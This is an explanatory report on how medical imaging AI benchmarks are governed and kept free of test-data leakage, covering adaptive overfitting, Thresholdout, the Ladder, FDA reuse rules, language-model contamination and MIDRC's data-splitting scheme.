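Many benchmark owners also build models. Chen and colleagues, for example, created BenchX and then used it to show that their own synthetic tumours improved a tumour detector. This is not improper, since a team needs models to try out a new benchmark. But an owner knows which cases are hard, chooses the metric and can finish its own model before releasing the data. Neither HHS document has a rule for this conflict of interest. At a minimum, the people who build the owner's models should have no access to the test answers, and any ranking should mark the owner's entries. Committee members should stay out of decisions about a benchmark on which their own models compete.

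In NORC's scheme, contributing hospitals keep ownership of their data and sign agreements that limit how long the repository may host it. These terms make it easier to persuade hospitals to join, but the benchmark can lose part of its test set when an agreement ends. Hospitals may also worry about results that make their care or equipment look bad. To address this, the benchmark's owner can publish scores under codes such as "Hospital A" and describe the scanner and type of patients, because buyers need to know the kind of hospital more than its name.

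Patients have had the least influence. Ryan and colleagues, like NORC, want patients on the governance committee, but US law allows only federal employees to govern repositories inside federal agencies, such as NIH's genetics database dbGaP. The Bridge2AI projects have used surveys, focus groups and public forums instead. These methods reach more people than a committee seat does, but they don't give patients a vote on companies' requests for data.

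Indigenous nations in the United States also assert collective authority over data about their members, and NORC would require anyone contributing such data to explain how they involved tribal leaders. For a benchmark, discussions with those leaders need to cover how results are reported as well as how data are collected, because a published score for a small community could add to stigma even if it identified no individual.

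### Correcting errors and changing versions

Owners rarely have a formal way to correct errors. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that the website of LIDC-IDRI, a well-known set of lung scans, marked errors and updated labels in red type. The NIH chest X-ray site mixed related datasets with job advertisements. The Cancer Imaging Archive's December 2025 notice is better because it lists the collections whose tumour outlines changed and the problems fixed, but users who had already downloaded the data would need to see the notice to learn of the changes.

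Suppose a review of the invented pneumonia test finds that three of the 15 patients the model "missed" never had pneumonia. The model's sensitivity rises to 85 out of 97, or 87.6%, although the model has not changed. It would then look better than a rival that scored 85% before the correction.

With each new edition, the owner should publish a list of changes and have earlier models rescored, as when a benchmark retires a scanner. *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data* also requires a named governance chair who certifies every release. The owner should probably publish corrections to ordinary label errors together, perhaps at the yearly audit that NORC recommends, so that scores stay comparable until the next update. The owner has to fix privacy errors, such as a patient's name in the data, as soon as a user finds them, and ask everyone with a copy to replace it. This is possible only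 if the owner knows who has a copy.

### Who pays, and what happens when the money runs out

Grants are easier to get for collecting data than for maintaining them. NORC warns that long-term governance is expensive and tells hosts to invest in staff, but it gives no estimate of the cost. Clayton and colleagues report that monitoring access often lacks sustainable funding, and that NIH holds the Bridge2AI projects responsible for sustaining the datasets it paid them to create. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that creators often cannot afford to maintain their datasets, so the datasets' quality declines.

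The Cancer Imaging Archive shows the advantage of a permanent funder. One division of the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) pays for it, NCI's imaging programme oversees the science, and the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research manages it under contract. Washington University in Saint Louis held that contract first, and the archive kept running when the manager changed. The disadvantage is that the archive depends on one government's budget and policies.

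When funding ends, open data usually survive somewhere, if only as unofficial copies. Controlled-access data can become unavailable even though they are still stored, because nobody is left to approve requests. A benchmark also loses the people who correct labels, add data from new scanners and score new models, so it may still be cited long after its data have stopped resembling current patients.

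Before releasing a dataset, its owners can plan for what happens when they stop maintaining it. They can deposit the open cases in an archive that provides permanent identifiers, as PhysioNet does, and name an institution to take over the controlled-access cases. Their agreements with hospitals should settle what happens to the hidden test cases if no one takes over. Where consent and privacy law allow, releasing those cases at closure would let others check the old scores, though no one could use them as a hidden test again.

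## What goes wrong when test data are seen during development?

A test score predicts how a model will do on new patients only if nothing about the test cases has influenced the model. Developers can break that condition by splitting the data badly, repeatedly testing on the same cases, or building on a general-purpose model already trained on those cases.

### Leakage through bad splitting

Splitting a dataset by patient prevents the most familiar kind of leakage, in which the same person appears in both the training and test data. A less obvious kind happens before the split. Brain scans can yield thousands of measurements per person, so researchers often keep only the few that seem related to the disease. *Machine learning for medical imaging* reports that some studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) chose these measurements using data from all participants before dividing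 the participants into training and test groups.

Suppose a study has 100 people, half of them with ADHD, and 10,000 measurements per person that are pure noise. By chance, about 25 of the measurements will have a correlation stronger than 0.3 with the diagnosis. The 20 people later used as the test set contributed to those correlations, so a model built on the 25 measurements will probably do better than guessing on the test set, even though it would not on new patients. Researchers can prevent this by setting the test set aside before they select measurements or rescale images.

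Cross-validation can have the same problem. Researchers divide the data into, say, five parts and use each part in turn to test a model trained on the other four. But if they adjust their method based on the average score and repeat the procedure, they are using the test patients to choose the method. *Machine learning for medical imaging* cites an experiment in which such adjustments produced better-than-chance scores on random data.

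### The best of 100 equal models

Testing many models on the same cases inflates the best score even if nobody changes a model in response. Suppose 100 teams each submit a model, every model has a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 1,000 cases. Chance moves each score by a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, so the winner can expect to score

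80% + 2.5 × 1.26 points ≈ 83.2%

Real models tend to fail on the same difficult cases, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.75, only a quarter of the variance in their scores is specific to each model. The margin the winner gains by luck scales with the square root of that variance, so it is half what it would be if the errors were independent.

| Number of equal models | 1,000 cases, independent errors | 1,000 cases, correlated errors | 10,000 cases, independent errors |
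|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 81.6% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 82.0% | 81.3% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of models. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard guarantee for models that nobody changes in response to the scores. With *k* models and *n* cases, there is at least a 95% chance that every score lies within this distance of the truth:

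√(ln(40*k*) / 2*n*)

With 1,000 test cases, there is at least a 95% chance that measured accuracy falls within 4.3 points of true accuracy for a single model. For the same chance to cover every model tested, the margin must widen to 6.4 points for 100 models and 8.0 for 10,000. Organisers can remove the bias that comes from picking the highest scorer by scoring the winner once on fresh cases, where a model with a true accuracy of 80% would get about 80%.

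### When developers respond to their scores

The error can grow much faster if developers use each score to decide what to submit next. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows why. A participant could use it on a test set of 1,000 X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia, without ever looking at an image.

1. The participant submits many sets of random guesses, each covering all 1,000 X-rays. Each set scores close to 50%.
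2. The participant keeps the sets that scored above 50% and discards the rest.
3. For each X-ray, the participant submits the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

The kept sets of guesses are right about 51.3% of the time, and a vote among many such sets is right more often than any one of them. The table gives the expected scores.

| Sets of guesses | Best single set | Majority vote | Vote on new patients |
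|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0% | 57% | 50% |
| 400 | 54.7% | 64% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 71% | 50% |

Quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the vote's false advantage, from 7 points to 14. In general, with *k* submissions and *n* test cases, the error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), compared with √((log *k*)/*n*) for models fixed in advance.

Few researchers would do this deliberately, but developers do a milder version when they keep only the changes that raise the test score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The analyst kept variables that had the same relationship with the answer in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a model. It scored over 63% on the test set, although no model could do better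 than 50% on new cases.

### Thresholdout

Banning repeated tests would solve the problem, but developers usually need feedback. Dwork and colleagues' program, Thresholdout, gives them as little of it as possible:

1. The developer has full access to the training data and sends the program a question about a model, such as its accuracy. The program works out the answer on both the training set and the test set.
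2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training result. The developer already knew that number, so the only new information is that the model has not overfitted.
3. If the difference is larger, the program returns the test result with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

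The program also adds noise to the threshold, so a developer can't work out the test score by finding exactly where the answer changes. The participant in the attack above could no longer tell a model that scored 51% from one that scored 49%, and so would have no basis for the vote.

The amount of noise is based on differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much any single record can change an answer. If no single case has much influence on the answers, a developer can't tailor a model to particular cases. Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in the number of test cases, provided the number of overfitted models is at most about the square of the number of cases. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), a plain-language account by one of the method's inventors, gives only the limit on overfitted models. *The Generic Holdout* states that ordinary reuse is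 limited to a number of questions proportional to the number of cases.

In the experiment with noise variables, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the test set, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about 4 points. When 20 of the variables carried a real signal, the analyst still found a good model. But the simulation used less noise than the proof requires, so the full guarantee doesn't apply to these results.

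In a multi-hospital benchmark, models often do worse on patients from other hospitals even when they haven't overfitted to the test set, and each such drop would use up some of the budget. Large neural networks can also score almost perfectly on their own training images, so developers would probably have to compare test scores with tuning-set scores instead.

Thresholdout is harder to apply in medical imaging, where researchers usually measure performance by AUC. Dwork and colleagues designed it for averages, in which each case counts once, whereas AUC compares every sick patient with every healthy one. In a test set of 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, one patient can change the accuracy by at most 0.001. But one sick patient is in 1% of the comparisons and can change the AUC by up to 0.01, so hiding that patient's influence takes more noise.

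*Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) extended some of the guarantees to AUC. In its simulations, ordinary reuse led to overfitting even when the developer received only one overall number per test. Thresholdout reduced the overfitting substantially and made the reported scores only mildly more uncertain. *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues, 2021) continued this work. A later paper, two of whose authors had worked on the AUC method, nevertheless lists it among approaches that need very large test sets or a great deal of noise. Both assessments may be right, since a modest amount of noise can work well in a simulation while a guarantee against every possible developer needs far more.

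### The Ladder

Participants in a competition mainly want to know whether they have beaten their own best result. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reveals little else. It scores each submission on the test set. If the score beats the participant's previous best by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

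With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 80%, submissions that score 74% and 80.6% both get back a score of 80%, while one that scores 81.4% gets back 81%. The published score can rise at most 100 times between 0% and 100%, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the test set.

The next table compares worst-case errors for a test set of 10,000 cases. It leaves out the constants in the formulas, so only the growth from left to right is meaningful.

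| Method | Formula | 100 submissions | 10,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public ranking | √(*k*/*n*) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| The Ladder | ∛(log *k*/*n*) | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Lower limit for any method | √(log *k*/*n*) | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The Ladder needs more test cases to provide this protection. Halving the error in its guarantee takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many under the square-root formulas.

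Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that sets the margin according to how much the new model's answers differ from the previous best model's. If the two disagree on 50 of 1,000 cases, the margin is about 0.7 points, so the new model needs a net gain of eight correct answers. When Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings hardly changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack, which barely changed its scores.

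The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a company used ten accounts, the test set would need ten times as many cases to keep the same accuracy.

### Successive versions of a medical algorithm

Companies update medical software after it goes on sale, and assembling a new test set for every update is expensive. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea of limited answers to this situation, so that the developer learns only whether the new version was approved. Four of the paper's six authors worked at the FDA.

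Even yes-or-no answers reveal something about the test data, because a developer may respond to a refusal differently than to an approval. Over 15 updates, the possible sequences of answers lead to 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 different tests. Suppose a regulator accepts a 10% chance of ever approving a bad version. The simplest safeguard, a Bonferroni correction, divides that 10% equally among the tests. Each test then gets about 0.0003%, which is so strict that the regulator would reject many real improvements.

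Feng and colleagues use the 10% allowance more efficiently. When a version passes, their procedure transfers its share of the allowance to later tests. It also accounts for the tendency of successive versions to make similar errors, which leaves fewer separate chances of a mistake. In the most powerful variant, the developer writes down an update plan in advance, such as retraining on all new data at fixed intervals. The procedure tests the planned versions internally, without reporting the results, and the closer the real versions are to the planned ones, the less correction they need. A developer who followed the plan exactly would need a correction for roughly 15 tests instead of 32,767.

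In one simulation, a developer tried to overfit to a test set of 100 cases over 50 updates. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. Without correction for reusing the test set, the test approved at least one inferior version in 75% of the runs. By the end, the test results indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The corrected procedures kept the rate of bad approvals at the intended 10%.

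In another simulation, with 800 test cases, a developer proposed 15 updates, most of them improvements. Under the Bonferroni correction, an average of two versions passed, and the approved model ended with an AUC of 0.75. Under the variant with an update plan, an average of 5.5 passed and the AUC reached 0.80. The methods ranked in the same order when Feng and colleagues used real intensive-care records to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, with 500 hospital admissions as the test set. The differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

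The method seems practical for regulators because it works with hundreds of cases instead of many thousands. But a company that receives only a refusal doesn't learn what went wrong, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that developers often want more detail. The method protects only against overfitting, so if the hospital's patients or scanners change, the reused test set becomes outdated no matter how carefully the answers are limited.

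### How much overfitting happens in practice?

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions, most of them outside medicine. Kaggle divides each test set into two parts. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. If participants overfit through repeated testing, public scores should be higher than private ones.

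In machine learning competitions, scores on the public test set were rarely much higher than scores on the hidden one. Among 34 competitions scored on accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues found large gaps between the two in only three, all of which had unusual test sets. One hadn't split its cases at random, another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people, and the third had a public test set of 90 cases. In the other competitions, gaps among the top 10% of submissions were typically under 1 percentage point. Many of these small gaps were larger than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions, so some overfitting probably did occur.

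One reason may be that most participants only check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, which is roughly all the Ladder would show them. Blum and Hardt point out that a team that does this learns little else about the test set. Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit.

*Machine learning for medical imaging* compared the winner's lead over the model at the top-10% mark in eight medical Kaggle competitions with the noise in the scores, measured as the spread of differences between public and private scores. In six of the eight, the lead was too small to count as real progress. In five of these, it was smaller than the noise, and in the sixth, a contest to outline collapsed lungs on X-rays, it was smaller than the fall from public to private scores. The winner was clearly ahead only in the competitions on COVID-19 abnormalities and on outlining nerves.

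The two studies measured different things. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% and each part of the test set has 1,000 cases. Its public and private scores will typically differ by about 1.8 points through chance alone. A winner's 1-point lead would be smaller than that difference, and so would count as diminishing returns even if nobody had overfitted. Five of the six weak results are therefore compatible with what Roelofs and colleagues found, though they raise doubts about rankings.

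Of the eight contests, only the collapsed-lung one shows a sign of overfitting. The Kaggle meta-analysis would have excluded it, because it covered classification contests and not those that involve outlining organs or lesions. Even this example is uncertain, since *Machine learning for medical imaging* notes that a shift between public and private scores can come from a difference between the two sets of cases.

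Medical test sets are also often small, and *Machine learning for medical imaging* cites evidence that overfitting is less of a problem with at least several thousand test cases. The contest with recordings from seven people fell far short of that if each person counts as one case. The reassuring Kaggle results therefore apply best when the test set is large, is split at random and has a private part that nobody sees until the end. Published research on popular datasets often has no private part. Hundreds of teams may have tried models on the same chest X-rays, and no one knows how many attempts failed before a paper reported success.

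### Contamination of general-purpose models

The text used to train large language models may include the questions and answers of public medical benchmarks. Suppose a model would normally get 80% of the questions right but has memorized the answers to a quarter of them. It would score 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 80% = 85%. Researchers could detect the inflated score if they could identify the memorized questions, because the model would score only 80% on the rest.

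Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested whether 14 language models had memorized questions from four medical question sets. They showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to write the question. The strongest models rebuilt about one question in four, but their accuracy stayed high on the questions they couldn't rebuild. This suggests that memory explains little of their high scores. However, the check is indirect, because a model can sometimes guess a question from distinctive choices and may have seen a question that it fails to rebuild.

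The same study found that the format of the test had a larger effect. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some questions may be unfair without the choices, but doctors aren't given four possible diagnoses to choose from. Accuracy fell most for the two models that Google had specialised for medicine.

Models trained on multiple-choice questions can memorize some of the answer options. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on medical question sets could regenerate 14% to 21% of the answer options that the researchers had removed. Models fine-tuned on 10,000 clinical records reproduced 3,192 pieces of information that could identify patients. Training on hospital records therefore creates a privacy problem as well as a testing problem.

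Some newer benchmarks appear to be absent from models' training data. *MedFact* (2025) gave each model the first half of a Chinese medical text from its dataset and found almost no overlap between the model's continuation and the original. *PersianMedQA* (2025) used Iranian medical exams from 2011 to 2024, and accuracy was no lower on the 2023 and 2024 questions, which were newer than most of the models' training data. The comparison by date is probably more informative, because a model that can't recite a text may still remember the answer. But exams vary in difficulty from year to year. *PersianMedQA* attributes a dip in 2020 and 2021 to harder exams, and easier exams in later years could hide a loss of accuracy on new questions.

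### Image benchmarks and false alarms

Contamination is harder to detect in models that handle both images and text. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) compared the images in three benchmarks with 1.85 million figures from medical papers, a common source of training data. For SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, one image-matching program flagged 19.8% of the images as having a very close match, and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. The team checked the 20 images with the strictest flags and found that the matches were the same type of scan from the same angle, but of different patients. This overlap suggests that SLAKE resembles the training data, which could make the benchmark easier, but it does not suggest that models have memorised its images.

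A separate check by Xu and colleagues used the order of the questions. A model that has never seen a benchmark file should assign its published order no higher probability than a random one, so they compared the published order with 10,000 random ones. All five medical and general models they tested on a public copy of the benchmark OmniMedVQA showed signs of having seen the file. BLIP-2, an older model without medical training, did not, which makes the finding more credible.

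Testing BLIP-2 also revealed several false positives. It gave the same signal as another model on PathVQA, a pathology benchmark, apparently because the file groups questions by slide. Two other popular detection methods flagged BLIP-2 for SLAKE, although it couldn't have shared the medical models' training data. Any claim of contamination therefore needs a control model like BLIP-2. A third benchmark, VQA-RAD, passed both the image check and the order check, and Xu and colleagues consider it the safest of the three.

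### Dependence on MIMIC

Research on hospital records relies heavily on MIMIC, a family of Boston hospital datasets that includes MIMIC-III and MIMIC-CXR. According to Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025), only 5% of studies that evaluated language models for healthcare used electronic health records, and most of the published results came from MIMIC or private data.

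Researchers usually make their own split of MIMIC into training and test patients. This worked well enough when each team trained its model from scratch, but many teams now start from a large model that someone else trained. If that model was trained on a random 80% of MIMIC patients, and a new team picks its test patients at random, about 80% of the test patients will have been in the earlier training data. To be sure that the model was not trained on its test patients, the team would have to retrain the large model without them, which few teams can afford.

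To keep test data out of development, Stanford released three datasets with a fixed split, covering 25,991 patients, and trained its own published models only on the training part. The split works only if other developers respect it too. The datasets come from Stanford's own health system, so they add a second institution to the research but don't replace external validation.

### Starting again with new data

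In *Camyla*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided old benchmarks by building CamylaBench from 31 datasets for outlining organs and lesions, all published in the journal *Scientific Data* in 2025. They included every suitable dataset from that year instead of choosing favourable ones. They used five of the datasets while developing Camyla, an AI system that designs and trains its own models, and kept the other 26 to test it.

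A recent publication date is a good but incomplete safeguard. The language models that run Camyla are new enough that they may have trained on some of the 2025 papers. One dataset's name, BONBID2023, suggests that its images were in use before 2025.

Using new data also doesn't prevent repeated testing. Camyla gets a score after every trial, and Gao and colleagues compared its best result on each dataset with the best of up to 14 standard models. Camyla averaged 28 trials per dataset in one run and 17 in another. If all these models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 28 would beat the best of 14 in 67% of cases (28/42), and the best of 17 would do so in 55%. Camyla won on 58% of the datasets in the longer run and 71% in the shorter one, while the paper's significance test uses 50% as the win rate expected by chance.

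The comparison is rough, because some trials failed and a win required a minimum margin. Camyla's largest gain, from 23% to over 41% overlap with the expert outlines on a set of lung scans, is too large to be luck, but that set was one of the five datasets used in development. Scoring each winning model once, on patients the search had never used, would show how much of the other gains is real.

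## How is a test set kept out of developers' hands?

Organisers of a hidden test have to decide whether developers may see the test images and how much the scores may reveal. The usual controls, from weakest to strictest, are publishing the images without labels, running developers' models for them, limiting submissions, returning only summary scores, and testing each finished model once. Organisers usually combine several.

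### What each control still reveals

Organisers can publish the test images and withhold only the labels, so developers run their own models and submit predictions. This costs the organiser almost nothing, but a developer can pay a radiologist to label the images, or train on them without labels. The M&Ms and MIDOG organisers gave teams unlabelled images from an extra scanner because such images are useful for training. The labels may also be available elsewhere. The RSNA pneumonia images came from the open NIH collection, so anyone who could match the images could have looked up the original NIH labels.

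Developers can also work out hidden labels from their scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no answers and the organiser returns the exact accuracy. A developer submits a set of answers, changes one and submits again. If the accuracy rises, the new answer is right; if it falls, the old one was. Repeating this for each answer reveals every label after 1,001 submissions, and cleverer schemes need far fewer. PhysioNet, which hosts data and runs competitions, withholds both the test data and the labels, and refuses requests for them even after a competition has ended, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

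With container submission, the developer packs a model and everything it needs to run into one file, and the organiser runs it on images the developer never sees. The organiser has to block the container's internet access and check its log files and error messages, because a program could leak image data through any of them. Developers can still learn something about the images from their scores. For example, in a test for collapsed lungs, a developer could submit a program that flags every X-ray showing a chest tube and ignores the lungs. If it had a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95%, the developer would know that 30% of patients with a collapsed lung and 5% of those without one had tubes, and that a model would score higher by looking for tubes.

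One way to compare the remaining controls is to count the maximum number of bits each could reveal about 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the full set of labels contains 1,000 bits.

| What the organiser returns | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong for every case | 1,000 bits |
| Exact accuracy, 100 submissions | 997 bits |
| Exact accuracy, 3 submissions | 30 bits |
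| Accuracy to the nearest point, 1 submission | 7 bits |
| Pass or fail, 1 submission | 1 bit |

An exact accuracy has 1,001 possible values, so it can reveal about 10 bits of information. These figures are upper limits, and real scores reveal much less because most fall in a narrow range the developer could have guessed. In the random-guessing attack described earlier, 100 scores produced a false gain of only 7 points. Still, the table shows why limiting submissions helps so much, and why a single list of which cases were answered correctly can use up a test set.

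Even under a strict limit on entries, luck can raise a team's score if the organiser counts only its best entry. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that MIDRC ran in 2023, in which teams' software graded how badly COVID-19 had affected the lungs on a chest X-ray. Each team could enter up to three containers in the final test, and only the best one counted. On 1,000 cases, the best of three models that each have a true accuracy of 80% will score about 81.1% on average if their errors are independent, and about 80.5% if the errors are as strongly correlated as in the earlier example. That increase is small enough to accept in exchange for letting teams try more than one model, though a regulator would want the company to name one version in advance.

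Summary scores hide the results for individual cases, except where a subgroup is so small that its score reveals them, as with the single Pacific Islander tumour in BenchX. Hiding individual results therefore conflicts with the need to report results by hospital, scanner and patient group. It is probably best to give developers only an overall score while they are still changing the model, and to publish the breakdown, without the smallest groups, once the model is final.

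When a finished model is run on the test set only once, the developer can use the result only to build the next model. But if the container crashes, the developer has no second chance. MIDRC dealt with this by running the competition in stages. Teams could first practise submitting on 12 cases. They then got scores on a tuning set of 197 X-rays, and finally submitted containers to be run on the 814 test X-rays, with no results until the competition closed.

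People who run a competition or prepare its test set could also leak test cases. MIDRC barred anyone who had helped to organise the competition, seen its test data or labelled its test cases from competing for a place, along with their direct reports. A benchmark owner that also builds models could adopt the same rule.

### The FDA's advice on reusing test data

Companies have to test new versions of their software, and new cases are expensive. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) discourages companies from testing on the same cases repeatedly but sets conditions for doing so. The guidance covers software that marks possible abnormalities for a doctor to check, such as polyps on a CT scan. It doesn't cover software that offers a diagnosis or moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, and it isn't binding.

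How much has to be new depends on what the company has changed. If it has altered only the way the software displays its marks, the FDA accepts that a fresh group of doctors, who know nothing of the earlier results, may be enough. If it has retrained the algorithm, the FDA wants new cases. A company that still hopes to reuse some should keep an audit trail and follow six rules:

1. Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
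2. Retire data from equipment or imaging protocols that no longer represent current practice.
3. Set a small, fixed limit on how many times a case can be used.
4. Keep a firewall around the data, so that people outside the regulatory team, above all those who develop the algorithm, learn nothing but summary results.
5. Log every use of the data, with the person's name, the test conditions and the summary results.
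6. Recruit new doctors for each study in which doctors read images with the software's help.

A second FDA guidance, issued the same day, covers tests of the software on its own. In it, the FDA repeats the first five rules and asks for test data that are "independent and sequestered" from the development data.

The audit trail has to show that no training cases got into the test set and that the company had finalized the algorithm before the test. It also has to cover earlier tests on the same cases, including results that the company never sent to the FDA. Otherwise, a company could test ten versions and submit only the best.

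Together, the rules about random draws and growth reduce the reuse of test cases. Suppose a company has 10,000 cases and draws 1,000 at random for each test. Each case has a 90% chance of not being drawn in a given test, so about 66% (0.9⁴) of the cases in the fifth test are new to testing. If the company has added another 10,000 cases by then, the figure is about 83%. The FDA doesn't say how small the limit on uses per case should be. With a limit of three, a database that stayed at 10,000 cases would be used up after 30 tests.

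The FDA also asks companies to report results separately for reused and fresh cases. If the software does better on the reused ones, the company may have tuned it to them. The FDA acknowledges that the confidence intervals will be wider for these smaller sets but expects the trend to be helpful. In the fifth test above, suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. About 66 would be fresh and 34 reused. With a sensitivity of around 85%, the difference between the two groups would be uncertain by about 15 points either way, so the check would detect only gross tuning. False alarms allow a more precise comparison. With 590 fresh and 310 reused healthy patients and a specificity of around 80%, the uncertainty falls to about 5.5 points.

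The FDA also recommends that a company compare its software with an earlier product on the same dataset if possible, because two sets of patients may differ in difficulty. This can conflict with the preference for fresh cases. A company updating its own product can do both by testing the old and new versions on fresh cases, but it usually can't do this with a competitor's product because it doesn't have the software.

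The firewall is the weakest of the six rules because the company runs it. The FDA compares it to clinical trials, where a monitoring committee sees interim results that are kept from the people who might change the trial. In a software company, the regulatory team and the developers have the same employer and the same interest in a good score. An inspector reading the log would miss any conversation that nobody recorded. An outside body can hold the test cases instead, as MIDRC offers to do, which removes much of this problem.

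### MIDRC's origin, partners and size

MIDRC began in August 2020 in response to the pandemic. The University of Chicago hosts it, and the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB), part of NIH, funds it. Three professional societies jointly lead it: the American College of Radiology (ACR), the RSNA and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. The initial award was $20 million, and MIDRC planned to upload more than 10,000 chest X-rays and CT scans within three months, according to UChicago News' *UChicago awarded $20 million to host COVID-19 medical imaging center*. Its open data commons, the part that outside researchers can use, launched in August 2021.

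Hospitals remove identifying information under the Safe Harbor method, then send images and patient details through a portal run by the ACR or the RSNA. MIDRC checks the quality of the images, puts the patient details into a common format and assigns each patient to the open set or the sequestered set. The sequestered set stays hidden permanently, and MIDRC reserves it for tests that support FDA applications. MIDRC also keeps some of the other cases private for a planned competition, uses them for testing once, and releases them when the competition is over.

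MIDRC (2024) reported taking in 309,270 imaging studies by April 2024 and releasing 172,889. By 11 February 2025 the totals were 567,397 and 189,997, according to *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness*, a talk by Kinahan, a University of Washington radiology researcher who works with MIDRC. MIDRC had taken in about 258,000 more studies in ten months but released only about 17,000 more. The 377,400 unreleased studies must include both the sequestered ones and a large backlog. If the released studies are 80% of those MIDRC had finished processing, about 47,500 would have been sequestered. That is consistent with a slide from MIDRC (2023), which appears to put the number at more than 29,000 in September 2023.

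These are large numbers for a hidden test set, but most of the images are chest images from the pandemic. Baughan and colleagues drew 5,000 patients at random from the open side to test their method of dividing the data. Some patients had several types of image: 41% had one kind of digital X-ray, 52% had another, 18% had CT scans and only 27 patients had MRI scans. A company with breast MRI software would have almost nothing to test it on.

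### How closely MIDRC resembles the US population

Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, compared the open data with the 2020 US census, and MIDRC's COVID-19 patients with national case counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By August 2022 the open data covered more than 40,000 patients from six contributing sites. The team measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each group's share in the dataset (*S*) with its share in the population (*T*) through their average, *M* = (*S* + *T*)/2:

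distance = √(½ Σ *S* log₂(*S*/*M*) + ½ Σ *T* log₂(*T*/*M*))

The distance is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. By this measure, MIDRC's patients as a whole resembled the census more closely than its COVID-19 patients resembled the CDC's cases. The comparison with CDC cases is hard to interpret because the CDC's records lacked race for over 30% of cases and ethnicity for over 40%. About 10% of MIDRC's race entries were also missing.

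A single distance doesn't show which groups are missing. Black patients made up 27.7% of the 5,000 patients that Baughan and colleagues drew, compared with 12.4% of the census population. If patients are grouped only as Black or not Black, the distance is 0.16. A dataset with 2.6% Black patients would have the same distance but would be far worse for checking whether software works for them. When calculating the distance, Whitney and colleagues also excluded any category that was empty in one of the two populations. If a group made up 10% of the population and the dataset had none of its members, the full formula would give 0.23, but their version would give 0.04. This exclusion probably made little difference here, because MIDRC has some patients in every main racial group.

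Whitney and colleagues suggest supplementing the distance with a simpler ratio, a group's share of the dataset divided by its share of the people with the disease. Clinical trial researchers usually accept a ratio from 0.8 to 1.2, though Whitney and colleagues consider that range somewhat arbitrary. With the census as a rough stand-in for the people with the disease, the ratio is about 2.2 for Black patients and 0.5 for Hispanic patients, who were 10.0% of the sample and 18.7% of the population. The shortage of Hispanic patients is the more serious problem, because weighting can correct for a surplus but can't supply missing patients.

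### How MIDRC divides its patients

MIDRC divides each batch of data as it arrives, in the order that Baughan and colleagues describe:

1. The program compares the patients' code numbers with those in all earlier batches. Returning patients go to the side that already holds their images.
2. It groups the remaining patients by hospital, then by type of image, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex at birth and ethnicity. A patient with several types of image counts under the type most common in the batch.
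3. Within each group of patients who share all of these traits, it assigns about 80% at random to the open side and 20% to the sequestered side.

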